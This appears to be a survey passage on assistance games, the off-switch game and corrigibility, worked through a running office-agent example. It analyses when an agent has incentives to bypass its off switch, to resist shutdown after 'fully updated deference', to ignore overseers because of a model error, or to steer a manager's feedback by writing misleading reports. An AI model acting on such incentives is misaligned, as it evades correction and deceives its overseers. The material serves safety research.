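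Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, traces the general result, that free information never lowers expected utility, to a theorem Good published in 1967. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Neth doubts both assumptions. Exact updating is generally too hard to compute, and any chance of updating wrongly can make it rational to refuse free information in some situation. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case may also refuse it. The worst-case planner in the office, for example, never asks, because asking carries a penalty of 0.1, which makes its worst outcome −0.1, while doing nothing guarantees 0.

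### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and learns from what the person does. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. Neither needs a separate instruction to teach or to learn, because both gain when the robot understands what the person wants.

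In the paper's example, a person values p paperclips and q staples at θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is the trade-off weight. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If her θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples and would make two of them if she were working alone. But the robot would then make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, and the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. In the best joint strategy, everyone with a θ between about 0.446 and 0.554 makes one of each to teach the robot their trade-off, even if they slightly prefer one kind.

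### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a human, U. The robot can act immediately (bypassing the human), switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the human is rational and allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then beats acting at once by the losses the human prevents, and beats switching off by the gains the human lets through. The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of the two:

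Δ = min{ P(U < 0) × average loss when U < 0, P(U > 0) × average gain when U > 0 }.

Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. For the office job, Δ is the smaller of ½ × 2 and ½ × 6, which is 1. This equals the value of asking.

The incentive to wait can be very small. Neth describes an assistant that is 90% sure its user wants a certain hotel and estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and waiting is worth 40.5, so the assistant would book without asking if the delay reduced that value by more than 0.5.

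The robot can gain from waiting only if it is uncertain about U and believes that the human's decision depends on U. If the off switch were pressed at random, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off.

### When the overseer makes mistakes

Suppose the manager gives the wrong answer with probability e. Waiting for her and then obeying is worth

½ × (1 − e) × 6 + ½ × e × (−2) = 3 − 4e,

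compared with 2 for acting at once. The agent defers if she errs less than a quarter of the time. Had it been 90% sure that λ was 1, acting would be worth 5.2 and waiting 5.4 − 5.6e, so it would defer only if she erred less than about 3.6% of the time. The more confident the agent is, the more reliable the manager has to be.

An agent that only asks can ignore an unreliable answer, so asking never hurts it if the question carries no penalty. If the agent must obey the answer, it can do worse by waiting for the human than by acting immediately, which gives it a reason to bypass the off switch.

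For a human who makes logistic errors, and a robot whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

Δ = σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and a correction is any decision that overrides the robot's own best guess. The second term is the loss that corrections would cause if they were random. In their example of when the robot shouldn't defer, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

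Later papers keep both conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is boundedly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game respects shutdown if four conditions hold. Two of them are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed.

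### When the agent knows something the overseer does not

The original game assumes the human knows everything the robot does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

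| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the best the user can do is refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, for an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to 1.75. So an agent can have a reason to bypass the user even when it has the right goal and the user is perfectly rational. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange limited messages, sometimes makes the agent defer less.

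*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking. In one example, a warehouse robot can sense that a shelf is about to collapse, but the floor operator can't. Fetching an item quickly is worth −840 if the shelf is unsound and 430 if it is sound. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she expects a value of 49 and would let the robot proceed if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot makes the hazardous grasp without asking.

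If the robot and the operator had agreed that the robot asks only when it detects a hazard, the question would warn the operator. Tong calculates that such an agreement is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average if the robot gives a 50% chance that the operator has these values. The office agent has the same problem if it can see that a job will lose more documents than the manager would guess, because her yes or no then applies to the job she imagines.

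### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, object that deference of this kind doesn't last, an argument set out in the essay *updated deference*. An AI that is unsure which of several utility functions is right may let people switch it off, because they know something about its goal that it does not. But it would do better to learn what they know by observing them and then pursue the goal itself. Once it has learned all it expects to learn, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

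Suppose the office manager errs one time in ten and the agent could work out her λ from old emails. Waiting for her verdict is worth 2.6, while bypassing her, reading the emails and then deciding is worth 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes the human's decision is the only source of information about U. They note that with other sources, a robot might disable its off switch, learn, and then decide.

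None of this harms the manager if the agent's model is right, since the agent does what she wants. But suppose she also minds when a job exposes confidential files, and would give up 20 hours to avoid one exposure. The agent's model has no term for this. The agent has correctly learned from jobs that exposed nothing that her λ is 1. The job that saves 8 hours and loses 2 documents now also exposes a confidential file, which makes it worth −14 to her. The agent values acting at 6 and waiting at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so it acts. Before it learned λ, it would have waited, and she would probably have stopped it.

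Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of assistance games. Russell replies that an AI becomes certain of a very bad goal only if its starting belief gave the true goal a probability of zero, which designers should never allow. He adds that if the starting belief rules out the true goal but allows one that is 0.1% worse, people would probably still be much better off than without the AI's help. Russell also argues that continuing to observe is an action, which the AI would submit for approval unless observing was certain to be harmless.

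Yudkowsky answers that the AI can stop asking before it is certain, once the benefit of more evidence is smaller than the drawbacks of gathering it. It then maximises the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, weighted by their probability. He expects that average to be far from human values under any rule for learning them that anyone can currently write down.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether the AI could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model. The office case supports that reading, because the missing term causes the damage and the agent only exposes the problem when it stops asking questions. Russell's 0.1% also refers to a difference in how good the outcomes are, not in the weights, and a small error in a weight can cause a large loss if the agent has extreme options.

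*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the underlying problem as getting an AI to take in one more yes-or-no answer about what people want. It lists three ways this can fail. The AI may remove the machinery that adjusts its preferences, manipulate people into stating preferences that are easy to satisfy, or predict what it will end up learning and ignore people who say the learning has gone wrong.

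### An error in the model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs games in which a single programming error removes the incentive to defer. An action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the alternative is worth 1. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the AI calculate 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice, and it ignores the human. When θ is 1, the action is really worth −50. This happens in only 5% of games, but the loss is large enough to make the average reward negative whatever the human does. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey it.

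With the same error in the office, the agent would calculate b + λh. It would value our job at 10 or 18 and never ask about it, although it would be as uncertain about λ as before.

If the AI always obeys a hard-coded shutdown command, the human can get an average of 0.9. But this fails again if the AI can avoid situations where the button works. Rewarding shutdown makes the AI shut down even when it is working properly. Compensating it for what it loses by shutting down works only if avoiding the button leaves it worse off. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that would work even if the rest of the system had serious errors.

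*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* points out in reply that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. That is fair, but an off switch is meant for cases where something else has gone wrong, so an incentive to defer that depends on the reward model being right is a poor substitute for one.

### Keeping some uncertainty, or ranking deference first

If deference ends when learning does, a designer could try to preserve it by stopping the agent from ever becoming sure. Suppose the agent always keeps 10% of its belief on λ = 5, whatever the manager says. If her λ is really 1 and she never errs, the agent values acting at 5.2 and asking at 5.4, so it asks every week if a question reduces the reward by less than 0.2. The answer is always yes, so these questions reduce the reward every week without benefiting her. If a question reduces the reward by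 more than 0.2, the agent stops asking, so permanent doubt doesn't guarantee deference.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Inflating the uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced its value, more sharply when it had more actions to choose from. The essay on fully updated deference adds that if no human behaviour could resolve an AI's doubt, the AI would have no reason to consult people and would act on the average, as an agent that can't ask does.

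Other designs require deference directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five separate utility terms in strict order of priority: deference, preserving access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task. No amount of task reward can outweigh the other four terms. Such an agent keeps deferring after it has learned λ, and also when the manager is unreliable. If she errs 30% of the time, obeying her is worth 1.8 and acting at once is worth 2. That loss of 0.2 is small for an agent whose model may be missing something. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines uncertainty with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked.

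### Training once and then deploying

A system that stops learning after training may not benefit from uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if an assistance game has a learning phase and then a phase in which the robot works alone, the best policy in the second phase maximises reward at the mean θ.

The deployed system must therefore be able to get answers and must have kept either a belief about the weight or a habit of asking. Astral Codex Ten questions whether developers know how to build such a belief into a system trained by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks. Russell objects that this problem applies only to deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that people program directly.

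A habit of asking may be easier to produce. Suppose developers train an agent in many simulated offices, half with a λ of 1 and half with a λ of 5, and let it ask for a penalty of 0.1. Asking earns 2.9 on average and acting at once earns 2, so training favours asking, even if nothing inside the network represents a probability. If λ were 3 in every office, asking would earn only 1.9 and the habit would not form. The average λ is the same in both cases, so the habit depends on λ varying during training. The agent in *The Oversight Game* (2025) likewise learns when to act and when to defer from the rewards it receives, not from built-in uncertainty about what the human wants.

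Researchers disagree about whether such a habit would last. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Christiano with the argument that training an AI by rewarding deference and penalising avoiding shutdown plausibly makes deference stable. Yudkowsky and Soares think a trained tendency not to resist modification is very unlikely to survive as an AI becomes smarter than people, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody changes it. The habit's usefulness also depends on the training that produced it. An agent that learned to ask in these offices would keep asking a manager whose answer never varies, unless it could remember what she had said.

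### Preferences that change

An agent with a memory can keep learning after deployment even if its network no longer changes. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, give a language-model agent written notes on each user's preferences. It asks before acting if the instruction is ambiguous and its notes don't help, and it revises the notes if the user corrects it afterwards. If a user's favourite drink changes from Coke to Sprite, the agent will bring Coke without asking, because it has no reason to doubt its notes.

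Liang and colleagues prove that both kinds of feedback are necessary. Suppose preferences change at most K times in T rounds and no round looks ambiguous to the agent. Without feedback after acting, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T. With a correction after the first mistake that follows each change, it grows only in proportion to K. Questions before acting solve a different problem. If a fraction γ of rounds is ambiguous, an agent that never asks makes mistakes in proportion to γT. If it asks k questions in each such round, and each has m equally informative answers, the combined number of mistakes is at most proportional to

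K + γT / mᵏ.

With 1,000 rounds, 5 changes, 200 ambiguous rounds and three yes-or-no questions in each, this comes to 5 + 200/8 = 30, up to a constant factor. In tests on household robotics and online shopping tasks, the agent with both kinds of feedback learned faster than versions with only one kind or with no memory.

In the office example, suppose the agent is sure that λ is 1, and halfway through the year the manager's λ rises to 5. The weekly job is now worth −2 to her. She loses 52 over the remaining 26 weeks if she can't object after the agent acts, but only 2 if she can. The proof assumes, however, that a correction reveals the right action. If λ has two candidate values, the agent can identify it from a "bad". If λ could be any number, the agent learns only that λ is now above 4 and would need to ask more questions. Feedback after acting also can't prevent the first mistake, which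 matters most when a job does harm that nobody can undo.

An agent could instead allow for the possibility that λ changes. If it thinks there is a 1% chance each week that λ has risen to 5, its doubt grows until a question is worth asking again. If the probability that λ has changed is p, asking about this week's job is worth 2p. If asking lowers the reward by 0.1, the agent would ask once p passes 5%, which takes six weeks. Liang and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, because it covers agents that see no ambiguity, but the agent has to guess how often people change their minds. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant whose user can have a different preference in every round. The assistant sees the user's action before choosing its own, and afterwards it sees the reward they both received, which gives it much more information than a yes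 or a no.

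## When the agent misreads the feedback

An agent can ask good questions, wait for the answers, update by Bayes' rule and still become certain of the wrong λ. In the second office, where the manager's λ is 2.6, suppose she judges each job from a report that lists only half the documents it loses. Neither she nor the agent knows that the report is incomplete. She approves when

b − 2.6 × (h/2) > 0, so b/h > 1.3.

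The agent starts with a uniform belief about λ between 0 and 8, assumes that she sees everything and never errs, and halves the range with each question. She approves at ratios of 4 and 2, objects at 1, approves at 1.5, objects at 1.25 and approves at 1.375. After six answers, the agent is sure that λ is between 1.25 and 1.375. It ruled out the true value at the second question, and further answers only move its estimate closer to 1.3. After the 300 observed verdicts that would have been enough to estimate λ to within 0.1, the agent would now settle on 1.3 with the same precision.

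The agent cannot detect this error from the answers, because a manager who saw every lost document and had a λ of 1.3 would have given exactly the same ones. By contrast, when the manager judged files only by their names, no single λ could explain her decisions, which might have alerted the agent.

Caution and deference don't help either. At a weight of 1.3, the agent values the search index at 2, the compression at 3.4 and the move to a new drive at 4.2, so it picks the move, which is really worth −3.6. Worst-case planning over the remaining range leads to the same choice, since the move still scores 3.75 at the worst-case weight of 1.375. If the agent asks about the move first, the manager approves it because she sees three lost documents instead of six. The agent makes this mistake even though it has no bugs and always obeys the manager, unlike Carey's faulty agent, which ignored its overseer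 because of a programming error.

### Where the belief settles

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, worked out where a posterior goes when no hypothesis is true. Under some technical conditions, it gathers around whichever of the hypotheses allowed by the starting belief has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the process that really produces the data. For a yes-or-no answer, if the true chance of approval is p and a hypothesis predicts q, the divergence is

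p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

averaged over the jobs the agent asks about. With each answer, the logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses moves on average by the difference in their divergences, so a small but steady advantage grows into near-certainty. For the half-sighted manager, a λ of 1.3 has a divergence of zero, because it predicts her answers perfectly.

Even an agent that interprets every answer correctly can fail if its starting belief excludes the right weight. Suppose the manager now sees every lost document and errs one time in ten. The agent knows this, but it considers only two values of λ, 2 and 4. If its questions cover all ratios evenly, it settles on 2, which mispredicts her answers only at ratios between 2 and 2.6. If three quarters of its questions are about jobs with a ratio of 2.3 and the rest are about jobs with a ratio of 3.5, it settles on 4, and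 20 answers typically give odds of about 43 million to one in favor of that value. The agent settles on the value that best predicts the answers to the particular questions it asked, even if the other value is closer to the true λ, and regardless of how bad the resulting decisions would be.

Adding more candidates fixes that failure but not the half-sighted one. An agent that assumes the manager errs one time in ten can start with 99% of its belief on 2.6 and 1% on 1.3, and three approvals at a ratio of 2 will still raise the probability of 1.3 to 88%.

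An agent with a wrong model can also estimate the value correctly but misjudge how uncertain that estimate is. Bayesians often report a credible set, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains that under a wrong model, the share of credible sets that contain the true value can be arbitrarily far from the stated probability. Suppose the agent asks about each job ten times, and the manager, who errs one time in ten, repeats her first answer from memory. With enough different jobs the agent still finds λ, but it counts each judgement as ten independent ones. One judgement justifies odds of 9 to 1, but the agent ends up with about 3.5 billion to 1.

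### Small errors in the response model

Missing half the harm is a large error. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines the effects of small errors. It studies learning from demonstrations, where a person performs a task and the learner picks the reward that makes the person's behaviour most probable.

They first prove that, for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, a person could behave almost exactly as the model assumes but have a very different reward from the one inferred. The squared error in the inferred reward is then more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

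The proof relies on a contrived model of human behavior. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter θ determines which numbers they like. The person behaves as the learner assumes unless θ is below 0.001, in which case they are a billion times more likely to pick from one very narrow interval. If the interval is narrow enough, the real and assumed behavior hardly differ. But if the one choice the learner observes falls inside the interval, it is strong evidence that θ is below 0.001, and the learner misses this.

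That construction doesn't work with yes-or-no answers, but small errors in the agent's model of the feedback can still matter. Suppose the agent assumes the manager makes logistic errors with β = 1, but the manager also presses the wrong button 1% of the time.

| Job (b, h) | Worth at λ = 2.6 | Approval the agent's model predicts | Actual approval | λ the agent infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | 0.8 | 69.0% | 68.6% | 2.61 |
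| (12, 1) | 9.4 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 7.4 |

The slips barely affect the estimate from the close case. From the easy case, the agent infers a λ nearly three times too high, because under its model even one objection in a hundred means the job can't be worth much more than 4.6. An agent that allows for slips in its response model avoids this error.

Hong and colleagues also prove a milder bound. The expected squared error in the reward is at most

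(2/c) × the average divergence between real and assumed behaviour,

where c is the least rate at which the logarithm of each choice's probability curves downwards as the reward parameter changes. The bound requires c to be positive, which rules out the contrived person. With logistic errors and β = 1, this curvature is h²p(1 − p) in the office, where p is the chance of approval. At the true λ it is 0.86 for the close case and 0.00008 for the easy one, so the bound is useful only if the data avoid very easy cases.

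The experiments support the milder view. In simulated grids and a version of the video game Lunar Lander, Hong and colleagues gave the demonstrator a known bias, such as short-sightedness or a mistaken idea of how the controls work. They also recorded 10 people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, and used a program that imitated these players as the true human model. The inferred reward improved as the assumed model came closer to the true one, and the researchers saw no sign that a small modelling error could lead to a terrible reward.

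Each experiment had only one unknown number, so the office is a fair comparison. But the researchers measured the error in the reward rather than the loss from acting on it, because some environments amplify small disagreements. They also warn that someone could rely on the bound without noticing that its condition fails.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, classify errors by kind instead of size. They ask whether a learner with unlimited data and a wrong response model would still find a reward under which the same behaviour is best as under the true reward. A learner that assumes logistic errors does so for any person who takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes. If only β is wrong, the learner also ranks all behaviours correctly. A learner that assumes perfect choices fails if that assumption is wrong in any way. A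 very broad class of models, including the logistic one, fails with any error about how much people discount the future or what their actions lead to.

In the office example, a wrong β is harmless only if the agent doesn't fix the scale of the manager's utility, so that the scale can absorb the error. Suppose her β is 2, but the agent assumes that β is 1 and that an hour is worth 1. If it learns only from her answers about the compression, it infers a λ of 2.2. The half-sighted manager is wrong about what the jobs do, which is the kind of error that Skalse and Abate find intolerable.

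Hong and colleagues, by contrast, show that their bound grows only in proportion to the size of the error when the error is about the future or the effects of actions. The two results are compatible because Skalse and Abate count any change in the best behaviour, however slight, as a failure. If a manager misses 1% of the lost documents, the agent would learn a λ of 2.57, which would rarely change its choice.

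### Estimating the judge's reliability

A developer who isn't sure of β should choose a low value rather than a high one, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Suppose the manager mistakenly objects to the compression, which is worth 0.8 to her. If the agent assumes β = 1, that answer has a probability of 0.31 at the true λ. If it assumes β = 10, the probability is 0.0003, so a single mistake nearly rules out the true λ. In the paper's simulations, underestimating β did much less harm than overestimating it. Underestimating β isn't always safe, though. Oh and colleagues' simulated user made no errors, and the estimate got stuck when the agent assumed logistic errors.

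Fitting β to people's actual behaviour also helped with some biases that aren't random noise. In simulations, it improved the learned reward when people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic. A learner given the exact bias often did much better still. In a study with seven people, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

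A lower β makes the agent less sure what to infer from the answers of a manager who sees only half the harm, but its belief still centres on 1.3. The agent could correct for this using the method's calibration exercise. If the manager applies an assigned weight of 3 and her verdicts switch at 1.5, the agent can infer that she sees half the harm and double its estimate. An agent that fits only β would mistake these one-sided errors for carelessness.

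### Modelling what the judge believes she saw

In an early experiment with human feedback, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people approved because it looked like a grasp. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest treating such approval as feedback on what people believed had happened. The robot would then learn that people like grasping rather than hovering in front of the ball.

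They describe each outcome by the strength of features such as hours saved and documents lost, and assume that its value is a weighted sum of these. The person uses the same weights when giving feedback, but applies them to the features they believe are present. If the agent knows those beliefs, it can solve for the weights and apply them to what really happened. For the half-sighted manager, it would solve b − λh/2 = 0 at b/h = 1.3 and get λ = 2.6.

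Some ambiguity can remain. If the manager never sees any losses, every λ fits her answers. If every job she sees appears to cause two interruptions for each lost document, her answers reveal λ₁ + 2λ₂, here 3.6, but not the individual weights. That sum is enough to evaluate real jobs with the same proportions, but not a job that loses documents without interrupting anyone. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible outcome can be written as a weighted sum of feature combinations that the person believed they saw.

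The main theory makes the agent's task easier by assuming exact numerical ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, and a known model of the person's beliefs. Lang and Forré relax the second assumption by allowing a broader model that can represent everything the true one can, provided that it also leaves no ambiguity. Meeting both conditions is hard in the office example. A model in which the manager may see any share of the losses covers the true one, but then the agent can learn only the product of that share and λ from her answers, so it would need other evidence about what she sees. Lang and Forré propose building belief models from the internal representations of large AI models, but they have not tested this.

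### Learning without a response curve

An agent can also avoid assuming how errors depend on worth. The curve that turns a difference in worth into a chance of preference is called the link function, and the logistic curve is the usual choice. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*, assume only that a better option is more likely to win, that the chance rises with the difference, and that ties split evenly. Their method improves the agent's policy without estimating a reward:

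1. Change the policy slightly in a random direction.
2. Let the old and new policies each produce some behaviour, and ask judges which is better.
3. Repeat the comparison many times and take a majority vote.
4. Move the policy in the chosen direction if the new version won, and in the opposite direction if it lost.

The change to the policy has to be small enough for the direction to be a good guide but large enough for judges to notice a difference. Zhang and Ying prove that the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer improve it, though a much better policy may exist. They tested the method on a simulated grid with simulated judges, comparing it with four others that assumed the judges followed a logistic curve. Their method did better in runs where the judges followed a straight line instead. Zhang and Ying call the experiments a proof of concept in a later version of the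 paper, *Sign-SZPO*.

This protects against a wrong curve but not against a judge who is wrong about the facts. The half-sighted manager would choose the move over the search index, because to her the move looks worth 4.2 and the search index 2. A thousand judges with the same report would vote the same way, and the policy would shift towards the move. The method also never estimates λ, so when its options change, the agent has to ask again to work out what to do.

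### When two sources disagree

A second source of evidence can expose an error that the agent can't detect from the manager's answers alone. Suppose the agent also has records of how long she spent restoring lost documents, and these point to a λ of 2.6, while her answers still point to 1.3. Each source gives a bell-shaped belief with a standard deviation of 0.1.

If the agent treats the sources as independent and correct, it multiplies the two beliefs using Bayes' rule and gets a bell curve centred on 1.95 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The agent is now more confident than before in a value that is nearly impossible according to either source alone. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that when sources conflict this badly, at least one of the response models must be wrong, and the agent should fall back on a broader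 belief.

In their example, an assistant books a flight for Alice. The options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Alice said she wanted the shortest flight, but in the past she has usually chosen cheap ones. The assistant could book the 1-hour flight based on what she said, or the $1 flight based on her past choices. But if an hour is worth $1 to her, the 5-hour flight is best, and if it is worth $2, the 2-hour flight is best. The assistant should therefore include the trade-offs in between in its belief, and ask Alice.

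In the office, a broad belief might be uniform between 1.3 and 2.6. Its mean is also 1.95, so without asking, the agent would compress the old files under either belief. But learning λ exactly before choosing among the three jobs is worth about 0.34 under the broad belief and only 0.02 under the narrow one. To get this benefit, the agent has to ask a question that avoids the faulty report, for example by showing the manager a full list of the lost documents.

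Krasheninnikov and colleagues' own method looks for rewards that would explain behaviour between what the two sources recommend. In a toy environment, it struck a good balance between caution and usefulness. No method avoids the trade-off entirely, because a belief broad enough to allow for any error gives the agent little guidance. The agent also has to notice that the sources conflict. If the records of restored documents came from the same incomplete report, both sources would point to 1.3. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their method trusts behaviour that both sources recommend, even if both are wrong.

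### Judgements that shift

So far the manager's λ has stayed the same while the agent learned. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how stable such judgements are by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants did up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the repeated questions 6–20% of the time on average. They did so most often when a question involved many conflicting considerations, and these are the close cases that an efficient learner asks about.

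Some of this is noise, which an agent can allow for. But the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and these models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Models trained on one person's answers mispredicted that person's held-out choices 16 percentage points more often in the least stable group than in the most stable group. In three of four tests, the models' errors also increased with time since training.

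An agent that assumes a constant λ will treat a real change in λ as a series of mistakes by the person answering. Suppose a manager's λ is 2 for eight months and then rises to 3.2, and the agent assumes that she answers one question in ten incorrectly. After four more months of similar questions, the agent is still confident that λ is 2, because most of the answers come from the earlier period. It begins to doubt this only when it has about as many new answers as old ones.

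Giving recent answers more weight would help here, but it could be a mistake if she is only tired. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer considerations over time. They may have been working out what they really cared about, or just saving effort. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't separate these explanations, and recommend asking people for their reasons. Their participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions over a few days, so doctors might be steadier, and longer periods might bring larger changes.

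### An agent that can influence the answers

The agent may also be able to influence the manager's answers. Suppose it writes the report she reads, and can either list every lost document or leave out half. It thinks her λ is equally likely to be 1.3 or 2.6, and it asks about the move before choosing among the three jobs. With the full report, she approves only if her λ is 1.3, but with the short report, she approves either way.

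The better report depends on how the agent's designers define λ.

| How the agent treats λ | Expected score, full report | Expected score, short report |
|---|---|---|
| λ is whatever her answer indicates | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| λ was fixed beforehand, and her answer is evidence about it | 3.1 | 2.1 |

Under the first definition, the short report guarantees a "good", which sets λ to 1.3, and the agent then scores the move at 4.2. It therefore prefers the short report, although the move is worth only 0.3 to her on average. Under the second definition, the agent knows that she would approve whatever her λ is, so it learns nothing from the short report. It would have to act on the average λ of 1.95 and compress the files, for an expected value of 2.1.

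An agent that is uncertain about the weight λ can gain by steering the human's answers towards a value that is easy to satisfy. An agent with a fixed weight has no such incentive, because the answers can't change how it scores outcomes. The incentive also disappears for an uncertain agent if λ is fixed before it acts and it updates correctly. Its posterior, averaged over the answers it expects, then equals its starting belief whatever it does. Its actions can affect how much it learns about λ, but it can't expect them to move its belief in a particular direction.

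In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can shift the reward it expects to learn. In their main example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 and being a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it asks the mother. It would ask her even if doing so reduced the reward by 1 under either career, since 9 is more than 1.

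The researchers trained agents in a small grid based on this example. One agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided asking and went straight for the banker's money. It calculated its own reward as 4.9, because it still weighted the two careers equally. Under the correct reward it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9.

An agent can still manipulate a learning process that is unbiased on average. Suppose a coin flip decides which side an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Suppose also that the agent can first arrange to be rewarded if the opposite side wins instead. The chance of either reward is still one half, so the process is not riggable, but the agent will make the switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore want a process to be uninfluenceable, meaning that facts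 outside the agent's control determine the reward and the agent only discovers them.

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to convert any process into an uninfluenceable one. Suppose someone will write a reward in an envelope in an hour. Designers can tell the agent to maximise the reward that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still tamper with the envelope, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what the person would have written. In the office, λ would be the weight implied by the manager's answers if somebody else had written the reports. Working out what would have happened may be difficult, though. Armstrong and colleagues also admit that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance.

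Fixing λ removes the agent's motive to steer, but the agent can still misread the feedback. If the short report is quicker to write and the agent assumes that the manager always sees everything, it will choose the short report for speed and learn 1.3. Training can also favour behaviour that influences the feedback, even if the agent doesn't plan it, as may have happened when users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

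The hardest case is an agent that changes what the manager really wants. If it loses documents every week, the staff may start keeping their own copies, and her λ may fall from 2.6 to 1.3. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this by letting the agent's actions change the person's reward function as well as the state of the world, and shows that existing alignment methods may then systematically reward questionable influence. The move to a new drive is worth 4.2 under the manager's new λ and −3.6 under her old one. An agent that always uses the new λ has a reason to make her care less about documents, but always using the old one would mean ignoring a change she had good reasons for.
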